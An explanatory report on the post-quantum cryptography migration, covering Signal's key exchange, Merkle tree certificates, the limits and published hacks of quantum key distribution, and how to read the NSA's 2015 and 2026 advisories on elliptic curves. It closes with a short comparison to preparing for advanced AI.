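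The reply is also larger than a kilobyte. To save time, Signal lets the other phone begin it before the whole key has arrived. Of the ciphertext's 1,088 bytes, 960 depend only on the key's 32-byte seed and a 32-byte hash of the key, so Signal sends the seed and hash first. Both phones then mix the ML-KEM secret with the one from the elliptic-curve ratchet. The exchange could take weeks in a slow conversation, so Signal's method suits people who write often. Both apps still use elliptic curves to prove who is writing, so someone with a CRQC could pose as a user's friend.

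### Why signatures lag behind

Most website owners install a single certificate for all their visitors, so the newest version of Chrome and a ten-year-old smart television must both support its algorithm and trust its root certificate. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* proposes that servers hold several certificates and send each browser one it can accept. TLS already lets a browser list the signature algorithms it supports, but choosing the right certificate also requires knowing which roots the browser trusts.

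Size is the other obstacle. Cloudflare calculated that using ML-DSA in every new connection would take up only 0.5% of its network capacity, so the burden would fall mainly on visitors. The median new connection to Cloudflare sends 8.1 kilobytes to the browser, and an extra 15 kilobytes would more than double the data on most new connections. Researchers at Amazon have argued that visitors would hardly notice, because a typical connection carries hundreds of kilobytes anyway, but only 15.5% of all Cloudflare connections carry more than 100. Their argument holds for a page full of pictures, but not for an app that makes many short connections over a weak mobile signal.

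In a 2021 test, Cloudflare found that some programs and network devices rejected certificate chains larger than 10 kilobytes. Adding 9 kilobytes, just below that limit, slowed handshakes by about 15%, but Chrome's engineers want to keep the slowdown under 10%.

### Merkle tree certificates

Google and Cloudflare hope to avoid most of the extra data with Merkle tree certificates, which let one signature cover a whole batch of certificates. Suppose an authority issues four certificates, A to D. It hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and then hashes the two resulting hashes together. It signs only the final hash, which browsers receive in advance. The website with certificate A sends it along with the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. The browser repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the hash it already has.

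Each doubling of the batch adds only one hash to this proof. For 16 million certificates, a website would send 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes, in line with Cloudflare's estimate of under 800. The proof replaces four of the five signatures in a typical connection, including the two from public logs, because the tree serves as a log. The intermediate authority's public key is also unnecessary.

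| Sent to the browser with ML-DSA | Ordinary certificates | Merkle tree certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 5 × 2,420 bytes | 1 × 2,420 bytes |
| Public keys | 2 × 1,312 bytes | 1 × 1,312 bytes |
| Proof | – | 768 bytes |
| Total | 14,724 bytes | 4,500 bytes |

Cloudflare thinks connections could become faster than they are with classical certificates. That seems optimistic judging by size alone, since the median certificate chain today is 3.2 kilobytes.

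In December 2026 Google said it was working with certificate authorities to make the new certificates available "very early next year", and that most other major browsers had announced support. Cloudflare is applying to become a certificate authority so it can issue them itself. In April it was planning to use them for visitors' connections by mid-2027, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. The short proof works only if the browser has recently downloaded the signed hashes, so website owners will need a second, larger certificate for programs that rarely update. They will also need a third, classical one for devices that will never support ML-DSA.

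## Would quantum key distribution be a better defence?

ML-KEM and all its alternatives depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved hard. Quantum key distribution (QKD) instead shares a key by sending single photons, which an eavesdropper can't measure without disturbing some of them. If the equipment works exactly as the theory assumes, the key is safe even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Real equipment doesn't fully meet those assumptions, and QKD provides only part of what a secure connection needs. Security agencies in the United States and Europe therefore advise against relying on it.

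### Sharing a key with photons

Bennett and Brassard (1984) introduced BB84, the most common QKD method, in *Quantum cryptography*, and it won them the 2025 Turing Award. The sender, Alice, encodes each bit in a photon's polarisation, the direction in which its wave vibrates. In the rectilinear basis (R), a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis (D), 45 degrees means 0 and 135 degrees means 1. A receiver who measures the photon in the basis Alice used reads the bit correctly, but measuring in the other basis gives a random answer and destroys the original polarisation.

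1. Alice picks a random bit and a random basis for each photon, and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he picks at random.
3. Bob announces his bases over an ordinary public channel, and Alice tells him which ones matched hers. They discard the other photons.
4. They openly compare a random sample of the remaining bits, perhaps a third. If the sample agrees, the rest become the key.

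| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice's basis | R | D | R | R | D | D | R | D |
| Angle sent | 0° | 135° | 90° | 0° | 135° | 45° | 0° | 135° |
| Bob's basis | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | R |
| Bob's result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit kept | 0 | – | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Bob's results for photons 7 and 8 are right only by luck, so he discards them too.

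Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, measures every photon in a random basis and sends Bob a new one that matches her result. Alice sent photon 3 as vertical, and Bob will measure it in R. Half the time Eve also picks R, reads a 1 and passes on a vertical photon, which causes no error. Otherwise she picks D and passes on a diagonal photon, so Bob's result is random and wrong half the time. Eve therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob compare. If they compare 20 bits, she has about a 0.3% chance of causing no errors. She can't copy each photon and wait to hear the basis, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown state.

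Real links also produce errors when nobody is eavesdropping, so Alice and Bob can't give up at the first mismatch. They assume that Eve caused every error, correct the errors, and then hash the key into a shorter one that she knows almost nothing about. This can remove most of the key. On a link between Russia and China through the Chinese satellite Micius, 2.49 million bits with matching bases were reduced to a final key of 310,000 bits, according to *Eurasian-Scale Experimental Satellite-based Quantum Key Distribution with Detector Efficiency Mismatch Analysis* (2023).

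### What the proof covers

Bennett and Brassard considered an eavesdropper who measures one photon at a time. According to *Security of Quantum Key Distribution*, Dominic Mayers gave the first proof of security against every possible attack in 1996. Peter Shor and John Preskill later simplified the argument in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*.

These proofs assume that the devices behave as the model describes, that Alice and Bob make truly random choices, and that nobody can alter their public messages unnoticed. If these assumptions hold, Alice and Bob can make Eve's chance of learning anything useful about the key as small as they like. This is true whatever computer she has now or gets later, so recording the public messages to break them in 2045 won't help her.

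The security proofs for practical systems still have gaps. Real transmitters use weak laser pulses instead of perfect single photons, and the number of pulses is finite. In *Security proofs for practical QKD*, Tupkary, Tan and colleagues (2025) found no single publication with a complete proof for a fully specified, practical version of BB84. Two newer papers attempt one, and other specialists are still checking them. Even a complete proof would apply to a mathematical model, so someone would still have to show that a particular device matches it.

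The guarantee also covers the key but not necessarily the message. To keep the message safe from unlimited computing power, Alice needs a one-time pad, which uses one bit of key for every bit of message. *Quantum repeaters* (2022) gives a typical key rate of 50 kilobits a second between neighbouring stations on China's main network. A one-time pad for a one-gigabit-a-second line would need 20,000 times that rate. Users therefore encrypt the message with AES instead, and 50 kilobits is enough for about 195 new AES-256 keys every second. The message is then no longer safe from unlimited computing power, but this is a modest loss because AES should survive a quantum computer anyway.

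### Knowing who is at the other end

Like any key exchange, QKD needs protection against an attacker in the middle. In Bennett and Brassard's protocol, the two sides agree on a short secret beforehand and use it to compute a tag for each public message. Each run replaces the secret bits it uses. QKD turns a short shared secret into a long one, but the two sides still need another way to share the short one. A company with 1,000 offices would need 499,500 such secrets to connect every pair.

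The alternative is to authenticate the messages with post-quantum signatures, which makes QKD depend on the kind of mathematics it was supposed to avoid. The added risk is limited, because forging signatures later wouldn't expose keys shared earlier, and cautious users could choose SLH-DSA. But software that can check post-quantum signatures can usually run a post-quantum key exchange too, without QKD's optical equipment. QKD also provides no signatures, so it can't protect software updates.

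### A hundred kilometres at a time

Optical fibre absorbs light, and ordinary networks make up for this with amplifiers. An amplifier copies the signal, so it can't be used on single photons. In a typical fibre, about 1% of photons survive 100 km, which is about as far as commercial systems reach. *A Guide to Global Quantum Key Distribution Networks* (2020) calculates that a transmitter sending ten billion photons a second would deliver about 0.3 of a photon per century over 1,000 km.

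Longer networks use trusted relays. Suppose a relay operator, Charlie, shares the key 0110 with Alice and 1100 with Bob. He announces 1010, which marks the positions where the two keys differ, and Bob flips those bits to get Alice's key. An outsider cannot work out either key from the announcement, but Charlie knows both. China's line from Beijing to Shanghai has 32 such stations over more than 2,000 km. If each had a 1% chance of containing a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be over a quarter. ML-KEM does not have this weakness because the equipment between the two ends never holds the key.

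Satellites help because light loses little strength in space. *Satellite-relayed intercontinental quantum network* (2018) describes how Micius gave ground stations in China and Austria, 7,600 km apart, a shared key for encrypting images and a videoconference. But Micius was itself a trusted relay, and it passes over a station for only a few minutes at a time.

Some newer designs put an untrusted station in the middle. Alice and Bob both send light to the station, which announces how their signals compare, but whoever runs it cannot learn the bits. In 2023 a Chinese group used a version of this method over about 1,000 km of fibre, but the rate was roughly 0.003 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take most of a day. A long chain of untrusted stations would need quantum repeaters, which are still at the research stage.

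### Blinded detectors and mistimed lasers

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, took control of the detectors in two commercial systems. A steady bright light stopped the detectors from responding to single photons and made them click only when a pulse was strong enough. Eve could then measure Alice's photons with a copy of Bob's receiver and send him a bright pulse for each result. The whole pulse hits one detector if Bob picks the same basis as Eve, but is split equally between two if he picks the other basis.

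On one of the systems, a pulse of 932 microwatts always triggered either detector, while half that power triggered neither. Bob would therefore register a bit only when his basis matched Eve's, and he would always get the same bit she did. She would have the entire key without causing any errors. Bob would miss half the pulses, but a QKD receiver normally misses most photons.

One manufacturer added countermeasures, and the other had already discontinued its model. Lydersen and colleagues saw such attacks as a sign that QKD was maturing, and pointed out that RSA had needed similar repairs. The comparison is fair, but software can be fixed overnight, while a faulty detector may need replacing.

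The untrusted middle station removes this problem, because neither Alice nor Bob has a detector to attack. It doesn't protect against flaws in the transmitter. A laser sometimes emits two photons in a pulse, and Eve could keep one of them and measure it after Alice and Bob announce their bases. To catch her, Alice mixes in weaker "decoy" pulses at random. If Eve blocks pulses with only one photon, which she can't split, an unexpectedly large share of the weak pulses goes missing.

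This works only if Eve can't tell decoys from real signals. Miller (2025) reports in *Micius, the world's first quantum communication satellite, was hackable* that she might have been able to on Micius. Separate lasers produced the two kinds of pulse, and in data from 2021 and 2022 some of them fired about 300 picoseconds apart, a gap longer than the 200-picosecond pulses. An attacker with perfect equipment could have distinguished the worst-matched pair 98.7% of the time. Nobody has such equipment, so the keys were probably safe from real spies in those years. But the main reason to buy QKD is its promise to stop an attacker limited only by the laws of physics, and by that standard Miller judged Micius insecure.

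QKD does have one advantage when its devices are flawed, which is that an eavesdropper must exploit the flaw during the transmission. A weakness that researchers find in 2040 therefore won't expose today's keys unless someone was already using it.

Device-independent QKD would remove most of the need to trust the hardware. Alice and Bob measure entangled particles, and if their results are correlated strongly enough, nobody else can know much about those results, even if a dishonest company built the devices. In one of the first experiments, in 2022, a group at Oxford took about eight hours to produce a 12-kilobyte key between two ions two metres apart.

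### The agencies' advice

The NSA set out its objections to QKD in October 2020, and its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* still listed them in July 2026. Besides the problems of authentication, relays and faulty devices, the NSA notes that users must lease dedicated fibre or manage their own transmitters, and that anyone who disturbs the photons can stop the supply of keys. It won't approve QKD for national security systems unless these limitations are overcome.

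People who distrust the NSA's motives can find much the same reasoning in the *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, published in January 2024 by France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish National Communications Security Authority. The agencies see a use for QKD only in "niche" cases, and add that no QKD protocol has been through anything like NIST's contest. They also mention a protocol that companies sold without a sufficient security proof and that later turned out to be insecure.

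Britain's position has changed little. The NCSC's 2020 paper warned against relying on QKD alone. The Quantum Communications Hub, a British research group, took the wording as recognition of the technology's progress and urged businesses to use QKD alongside post-quantum algorithms. But in August 2025, the NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies* again ruled out support for government or military use of QKD. It told other organisations not to rely on QKD alone or count it as evidence of security in official assessments.

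DSIT's *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), a study for the British government, shows how few customers QKD has. The researchers wanted to interview at least 15 users but managed only six. Every use they identified was research, a testbed or a pilot. Two-thirds of their 38 interviewees were QKD suppliers or academics, yet the interviewees broadly agreed that QKD was unlikely to become a dominant or standalone technology. Many did see its present limits as signs of immaturity rather than fundamental flaws.

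### Why governments still build the networks

China has connected the Beijing–Shanghai line to satellite stations in a network that covers 4,600 km. All 27 EU countries have joined EuroQCI, the European Commission's programme to link government sites by fibre and satellite. They include France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, whose own security agencies consider quantum key distribution immature.

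This is less contradictory than it looks, because the same skills and components may one day be used to connect quantum computers and sensors. Britain likewise plans to have the world's most advanced quantum network by 2035, and the NCSC supports that goal. The networks show that governments want a quantum industry and that QKD works at scale with trusted relays, but they are poor evidence that QKD protects data better than ML-KEM.

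Supporters have a stronger argument for using QKD together with post-quantum cryptography. If Alice and Bob hash a QKD key together with an ML-KEM key, a corrupt relay operator would still have to break ML-KEM, and someone who breaks ML-KEM in 2045 would still lack the QKD key. In an earlier paper, *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, ANSSI allowed for this kind of extra layer on direct links, provided that it didn't take money from defences against current threats.

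### Do the lattice results help the case?

The quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 makes it more attractive to have a second layer that doesn't use lattices, but that layer can be mathematical too. CIRG responded by urging NIST and other standards bodies to prioritise more public-key schemes of diverse designs, even less efficient ones. An organisation that can afford a dedicated fibre for QKD could instead run HQC, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece together, which takes about 287 kilobytes per key exchange, or just over two milliseconds to send on a gigabit line.

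QKD would be more valuable if someone found a way to break every public-key scheme at once. Even then, a courier with a one-terabyte drive of random bits would be a cheap alternative, delivering as much key as a 50-kilobit-per-second QKD link produces in five years. Somebody might copy the drive on the way, and both ends must store the bits safely and erase each part after use, so QKD is better where keys have to be fresh. A bank with two data centres 40 km apart, its own fibre between them and records that must stay secret for 50 years might reasonably add QKD once the post-quantum algorithms are in place.

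## What can outsiders infer from the NSA's warnings of 2015 and 2026?

The NSA has changed its public advice on cryptography twice in eleven years without giving all its reasons. In August 2015 it told suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. In December 2026 it told them to hurry, because AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Outsiders don't know what the agency knows, but they can ask whether it would have given the same advice if it had no secret to protect.

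### Twenty years of support for elliptic curves

The 2015 advice came as a surprise because the NSA had promoted elliptic curves since the 1990s. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, describe a standards meeting in December 1995 at which supporters of RSA were casting doubt on the newer method. The NSA's representative left to make a phone call, then came back and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for every US government agency, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the NSA paid the company Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents on the technology. (Neal Koblitz is one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he is not a neutral historian.)

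In February 2005 the NSA announced Suite B, a set of published algorithms for protecting classified information up to Top Secret. It left out RSA. The main choices were P-256 and P-384, presumably P-256 for Secret information, with about 128 bits of security, and P-384 for Top Secret, with about 192. Companies and agencies were slow to convert, so in 2010 the NSA allowed 2048-bit RSA for Secret information during the transition.

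In August 2015 the NSA advised anyone who had not yet converted to elliptic curves against "making a significant expenditure to do so at this point". It said progress in quantum computing had made clear that elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped". Existing users could keep their curves until new standards arrived, but the NSA dropped P-256 from its list and kept P-384. It also began accepting RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, even though a 3,072-bit RSA key is about as hard to break on an ordinary computer as P-256.

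### What might the agency have known in 2015?

Threatpost reported that cryptographers did not believe the NSA's official reason. In *Why Is the NSA Moving Away from Elliptic Curve Cryptography?*, Schneier (2015) summarised the motives that Koblitz and Menezes considered, including a new attack on elliptic curves, political damage from the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, and a real fear of quantum computers.

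A secret advance in quantum computing would explain the apparent haste. To Koblitz and Menezes, the NSA seemed to be suggesting that practical quantum computers were so close that RSA users should skip elliptic curves. But the leaked NSA slides of 2013 showed no real evidence of a breakthrough, according to G5 Cyber Security's *A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering*. The agency also kept approving P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for Top Secret information, although Shor's algorithm would break both and the replacements were years away. It is unlikely to have done so if it expected a CRQC within a few years.

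A secret attack on elliptic curves would explain the removal of P-256 better, but Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the NSA had one, for several reasons. Journalists and experts who had seen the Snowden documents found no sign that the NSA was ahead of outside researchers in solving the elliptic-curve problem. If the agency had found an efficient general attack in the early 1990s, they found it hard to believe that nobody else had thought of it since. The NSA's defensive branch, which first promoted the curves, was not known to have weakened standards. Promoting a system it knew to be weak would also have exposed American users to any foreign government that found the same attack.

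These are good arguments that the NSA had not been hiding an efficient attack all along. They are weaker against the possibility that it found an attack after 2005 that requires a lot of computing power. An agency that had found such an attack might well have stopped recommending the smallest curve without explaining why.

Another suspicion was that the NSA had chosen bad curves on purpose. It had supplied P-256 and related curves in the late 1990s by hashing a seed, a random-looking number, and using the result to set each curve's coefficients. Nobody could choose a weak curve directly this way, but the NSA could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw that only the NSA knew about. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that for this to work, about 2²⁰⁹ of the 2²⁵⁷ possible curves for P-256 would have to be weak, according to Matthew Green's *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, quoted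 in *Abandoning ECC* (Garret, 2015). That is only one in 2⁴⁸, or roughly one in 280 trillion, but it would still be a far larger class than any known set of weak curves. Green thought that such a large class would call into question the use of elliptic curves at all, so replacing the NSA's curves with others would not help much.

Researchers at Anthropic largely settled the matter in October 2026, when they recovered the lost method used to generate the seeds. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, reports that two NSA engineers had used an ordinary random-number generator started from the time. If each seed depended only on a clock that counted whole seconds, ten years would have given about 2²⁸ possible seeds, far fewer than the 2⁴⁸ needed to search for a weak curve. This clears these particular curves, but it doesn't show whether all curves of that size are weaker than people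 thought.

The political explanation has some support. People at NIST noticed that the NSA was not taking an active part in discussions of new curves, as one might expect after the Snowden leaks damaged its reputation. But if the agency had wanted to distance itself from curves it had supplied, it would have dropped P-384 too.

That leaves the official reason, which is more convincing given how slowly the NSA's customers replace equipment. Suppose that in 2015 a military network needed 20 years to migrate and its secrets had to last for 50. X + Y was 70, so a CRQC at any time before 2085 would have exposed something. The NSA didn't need secret knowledge to worry about that, or to see that two migrations would cost more than one. It had also learned from ten years of Suite B that old systems would stay in use for much longer than planned, as it admitted in an answer quoted in *Did AI rediscover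 a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). This explains the return of RSA.

The loss of P-256 also has an ordinary explanation. The new list covered everything up to Top Secret with one set of algorithms, and Suite B had already used P-384 at that level. RSA would have needed keys of about 7,680 bits to match P-384, which little equipment could handle, so 3,072 bits looks like a compromise. Long planning horizons explain the whole announcement fairly well, though they don't rule out a secret attack.

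### The events of December 2026

When the NSA announced new post-quantum measures on 1 October 2026, it still cited only quantum computers as the reason, according to its *News & Highlights* (2026). Its reasons had changed two months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | The NSA tells owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up migration, and publishes technical advice. It also issues a joint statement with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. |
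| 3 December | British officials confirm that an undisclosed discovery exists. Google announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. |
| 4 December | News spreads that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 certificates, without a cut-off date. |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that their unreleased models found weaknesses. |
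| 7 December | The New York Times reports that the weakness affects elliptic curves. |

In the joint statement of 2 December, which Matishak and Martin quote, the agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". British officials saw no immediate threat, according to a report that Tsai quotes.

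At first, outsiders could not tell whether the 2026 warning reflected anything new. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, and Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*, noted that the NSA had not said whether the private disclosures went beyond those papers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and lie in the underlying mathematics. Software companies therefore cannot patch them as they patched KyberSlash, and must change the algorithm or the key size.

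The companies and agencies have not named the affected algorithms, described the method or said what resources it requires. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that they have not even said whether it breaks anything outright or only reduces a safety margin. Everything more specific is inference or comes from unofficial sources.

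### Reading the NSA's list

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded on the day of the warning that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, and other engineers quickly adopted his interpretation. He reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it on. The NSA mentioned no progress on building one, so he inferred that the AI models had found an attack that works on ordinary computers.

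The NSA told operators to record which algorithms they use and to look especially for any that it has not approved. His main clue was its list of examples, which included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. The list also included EdDSA, a signature method whose usual version runs on the same curve as X25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly relies on groups of about 256 bits. The NSA suggested P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for new root certificates and tolerated 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems. RSA-2048 is weaker than P-256 against the best published attacks, so this order of preference is odd unless something has happened to P-256.

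The NSA's guidance may be less odd than it looks. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, observed that it had specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in 2025, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. The security developer Matthew Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explained that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so it is not calling the others insecure by leaving them out. The agency may also tolerate 2,048-bit RSA only because of what old equipment can run.

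In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin mostly agreed with Valsorda's reading. He also took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that the models had made no progress on factoring.

If Valsorda is right, the advice gives a rough idea of how good the attack could be. The best published attack on an elliptic curve takes about 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit key. The other two rows of the table show hypothetical improvements on that attack.

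| Exponent of the attack | P-256 | P-384 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the key length (best published) | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² |
| A third of the key length | 2⁸⁵ | 2¹²⁸ |
| A quarter of the key length | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁹⁶ |

An attack on P-256 with an exponent of a third would take far less work than the 2¹¹¹ operations of Bitcoin mining in 2022. It might let a rich state break selected P-256 keys, while P-384 would be as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. With an exponent of a quarter, P-384 would be in danger too, and the NSA would have been reckless to offer it as a stopgap. This reasoning fails if the attack depends on some feature of the curve other than its size. Outsiders can't tell from the NSA's list whether it does, because the list includes only two curves.

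### What Chrome's decision adds

Google's decision is better evidence than the list, because Google would not have made it merely to repeat old guidance. After the deadline, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority with a P-256 key. By Hurst's count, 23% of certificates depend on such keys, and Google's own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points. It therefore has the most work to do, and Google imposed that work on itself in December, when most operations teams avoid changes. Hurst, who had been cautious about Valsorda's reading two days earlier, wrote that Chrome's rule supported it.

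The scope of the rule is also informative. Chrome will reject P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities but not, for now, those that belong to individual websites, although Google encourages site owners to replace them. A little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to figures in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). Protecting certificate authorities' keys first makes sense if breaking one key is very expensive, because an attacker would then choose a key that let them forge a certificate for any website. It is also the quickest change to make, since only eight organisations have to act.

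Mozilla's announcement may not be independent evidence for Valsorda's inference. Hurst reports that Mozilla described a significant advance in classical cryptanalysis, meaning attacks by ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. But Mozilla told Reuters that it had no inside information about the discoveries, so it may have been relying on the same public clues as everyone else.

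Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that rumours about 256-bit curves had gone from vague to specific by 5 December. Volz and Savage (2026) then reported in *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança*, a Portuguese version of their New York Times article, that the discoveries involved a common internet encryption standard and had caused concern inside the Trump administration. The newspaper's sources identified the standard as elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. Neither company had publicly confirmed this as of 8 December.

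The evidence makes it likely that AI models have found a better classical attack on at least some 256-bit curves, but it does not show that anyone has the resources to run one. Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who had opposed pure ML-KEM at the IETF, told Reuters that nothing the browser makers had done indicated that they believed P-256 could be broken in practice today. The two companies that know the details are moving their migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and finishing critical systems sooner, which suggests a threat within a few years.

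For recorded traffic, such an attack would change the meaning of Z in Mosca's inequality, because messages protected only by X25519 or P-256 would become readable once somebody could afford it, even if nobody ever built a CRQC. An expensive attack would threaten only the most valuable recordings. Bellovin noted that he does not much care who reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years, but that the NSA has secrets to keep for at least that long.

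### Why the web stayed on the smaller curve

Website owners could have used P-384 all along, and Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, already uses it in its elliptic-curve intermediates. Google Trust Services does not, partly because of speed. According to Hurst, planners also expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time, so the larger one seemed to offer no extra protection against that threat.

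The arithmetic partly supports them. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows at most roughly with the cube of the key length, so moving from 256 to 384 bits makes a quantum attack take at most about 3.4 times as long. That might delay a break by months. Against the best published classical attack, the same change multiplies the work by 2⁶⁴. It also makes the signatures and keys in a typical web connection half again as large, at 672 bytes, and browsers take longer to check them. Someone who thought the classical security of P-256 was beyond doubt would see only these drawbacks. The NSA's customers used the larger curve anyway, which gave them a margin against a better classical attack, a threat most planners had left out.

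### Did the NSA know all along?

Wang, a blogger, connects the two warnings by proposing that the NSA has known since 2015 or earlier of an attack on 256-bit curves that takes a lot of computation, and that AI models have now rediscovered it. According to Wang, Menezes now suspects this too, although in 2015 he and Koblitz gave reasons to doubt that the NSA had a secret attack. The events of December weaken one of those reasons. If the new attack is on elliptic curves, outside researchers missed it for about forty years, which makes it easier to believe that the NSA found something they had not.

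Wang asks how the NSA could trust P-384 if it had learned of the attack only weeks earlier, since new attacks tend to improve. But the agency doesn't need much confidence in P-384 to offer it as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet use post-quantum algorithms. Wang also thinks that secret knowledge of weak curves would explain why the NSA disliked hybrids. Yet the new advisory permits them, and Valsorda takes this as support for the agency's stated reason, simplicity. Both the earlier dislike and the new permission are weak evidence, because a hybrid would keep the full strength of ML-KEM even if X25519 gave no protection.

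Other US government decisions are harder to reconcile with this explanation. NIST, which consults the NSA on such standards, still allowed ordinary federal agencies to use P-256, and in 2023 it approved Ed25519, a signature method that uses another 256-bit curve. If the NSA knew of the attack, it let its own government adopt a curve that a foreign service might also have learned to break. Its codebreakers might have kept the secret from the colleagues who advise NIST, but that is a second assumption, and there is no evidence for it.

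### Publish or withhold?

OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Secrecy is unusually well justified here, because the owners of millions of servers need months to replace the affected keys. A published method would also help anyone who has already recorded traffic protected only by these curves.

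The vagueness of the warnings also did harm. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He soon advised them instead to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. An administrator who acted on the first message might have spent the week replacing RSA keys that the NSA still accepts. Johnson describes fears that banks and much of the internet were only days or weeks from being vulnerable. Without a published attack, outside cryptographers also can't check whether P-384 is safe for now.

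In *The New Crypto Wars*, the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) warns against giving a few institutions a permanent monopoly over such discoveries. The companies oppose limits on research, and paraphrase the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser as arguing that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong reason to let the companies keep looking, but it doesn't settle whether they should publish what they find.

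Her premise does suggest that secrecy can gain only limited time. Tangermann reports that, according to the New York Times's sources, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI worked without hints, as the joint statement implies, a third laboratory might need only months to do the same.

The government could name the affected curves and say roughly how much computation the attack takes while keeping the method secret. That would show rival laboratories where to look, but anyone skilled enough to use that hint can already get it from the NSA's list and Chrome's rule. Administrators who can't interpret such hints would gain the most from a plain statement. The companies could also prove their claim without explaining the attack. For example, outsiders could generate a public key on a 160-bit curve, where the best published attack takes about 2⁸⁰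 steps, and the companies could then announce the matching private key.

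## How far does the comparison with preparing for advanced AI hold?

Post-quantum migration is a good guide to when to start preparing for advanced AI, because in both cases the last safe moment to start may pass before anyone knows when the technology will arrive. It is a much poorer guide to what to build, because cryptographers know what Shor's algorithm would break and can specify a replacement, while AI researchers do not agree on what the danger is or how to define a safe system.

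### Who has compared them

Little has been written directly on this comparison. Several writers compare AI safety with the general habits of cryptographers, but there seems to be no full-length comparison with the post-quantum campaign. Writers on post-quantum migration usually compare it to Y2K instead. Gartner's analysts do so, according to SC Media, and *Quantum Y2K* (2026) warns that programmers may again assume that somebody will replace their software in time.

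The broader comparison draws on Bruce Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). Buyers of a toy ant farm had to mail in a card with their address to receive the ants. Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address someone wrote on the card.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this way of thinking to AI in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A programmer who fears that someone will steal a password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia". A better designer stores only a hash of each password, so a thief gains little by reading the file. This design is safer because it doesn't depend on keeping the file hidden.

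Yudkowsky once proposed monitoring how fast an AI system improved while its operators slept, and someone objected that it was unlikely to improve so quickly. He answered that designers shouldn't have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, whether that takes a month or a millisecond. In Mosca's terms, he wanted a design that is safe for any value of Z.

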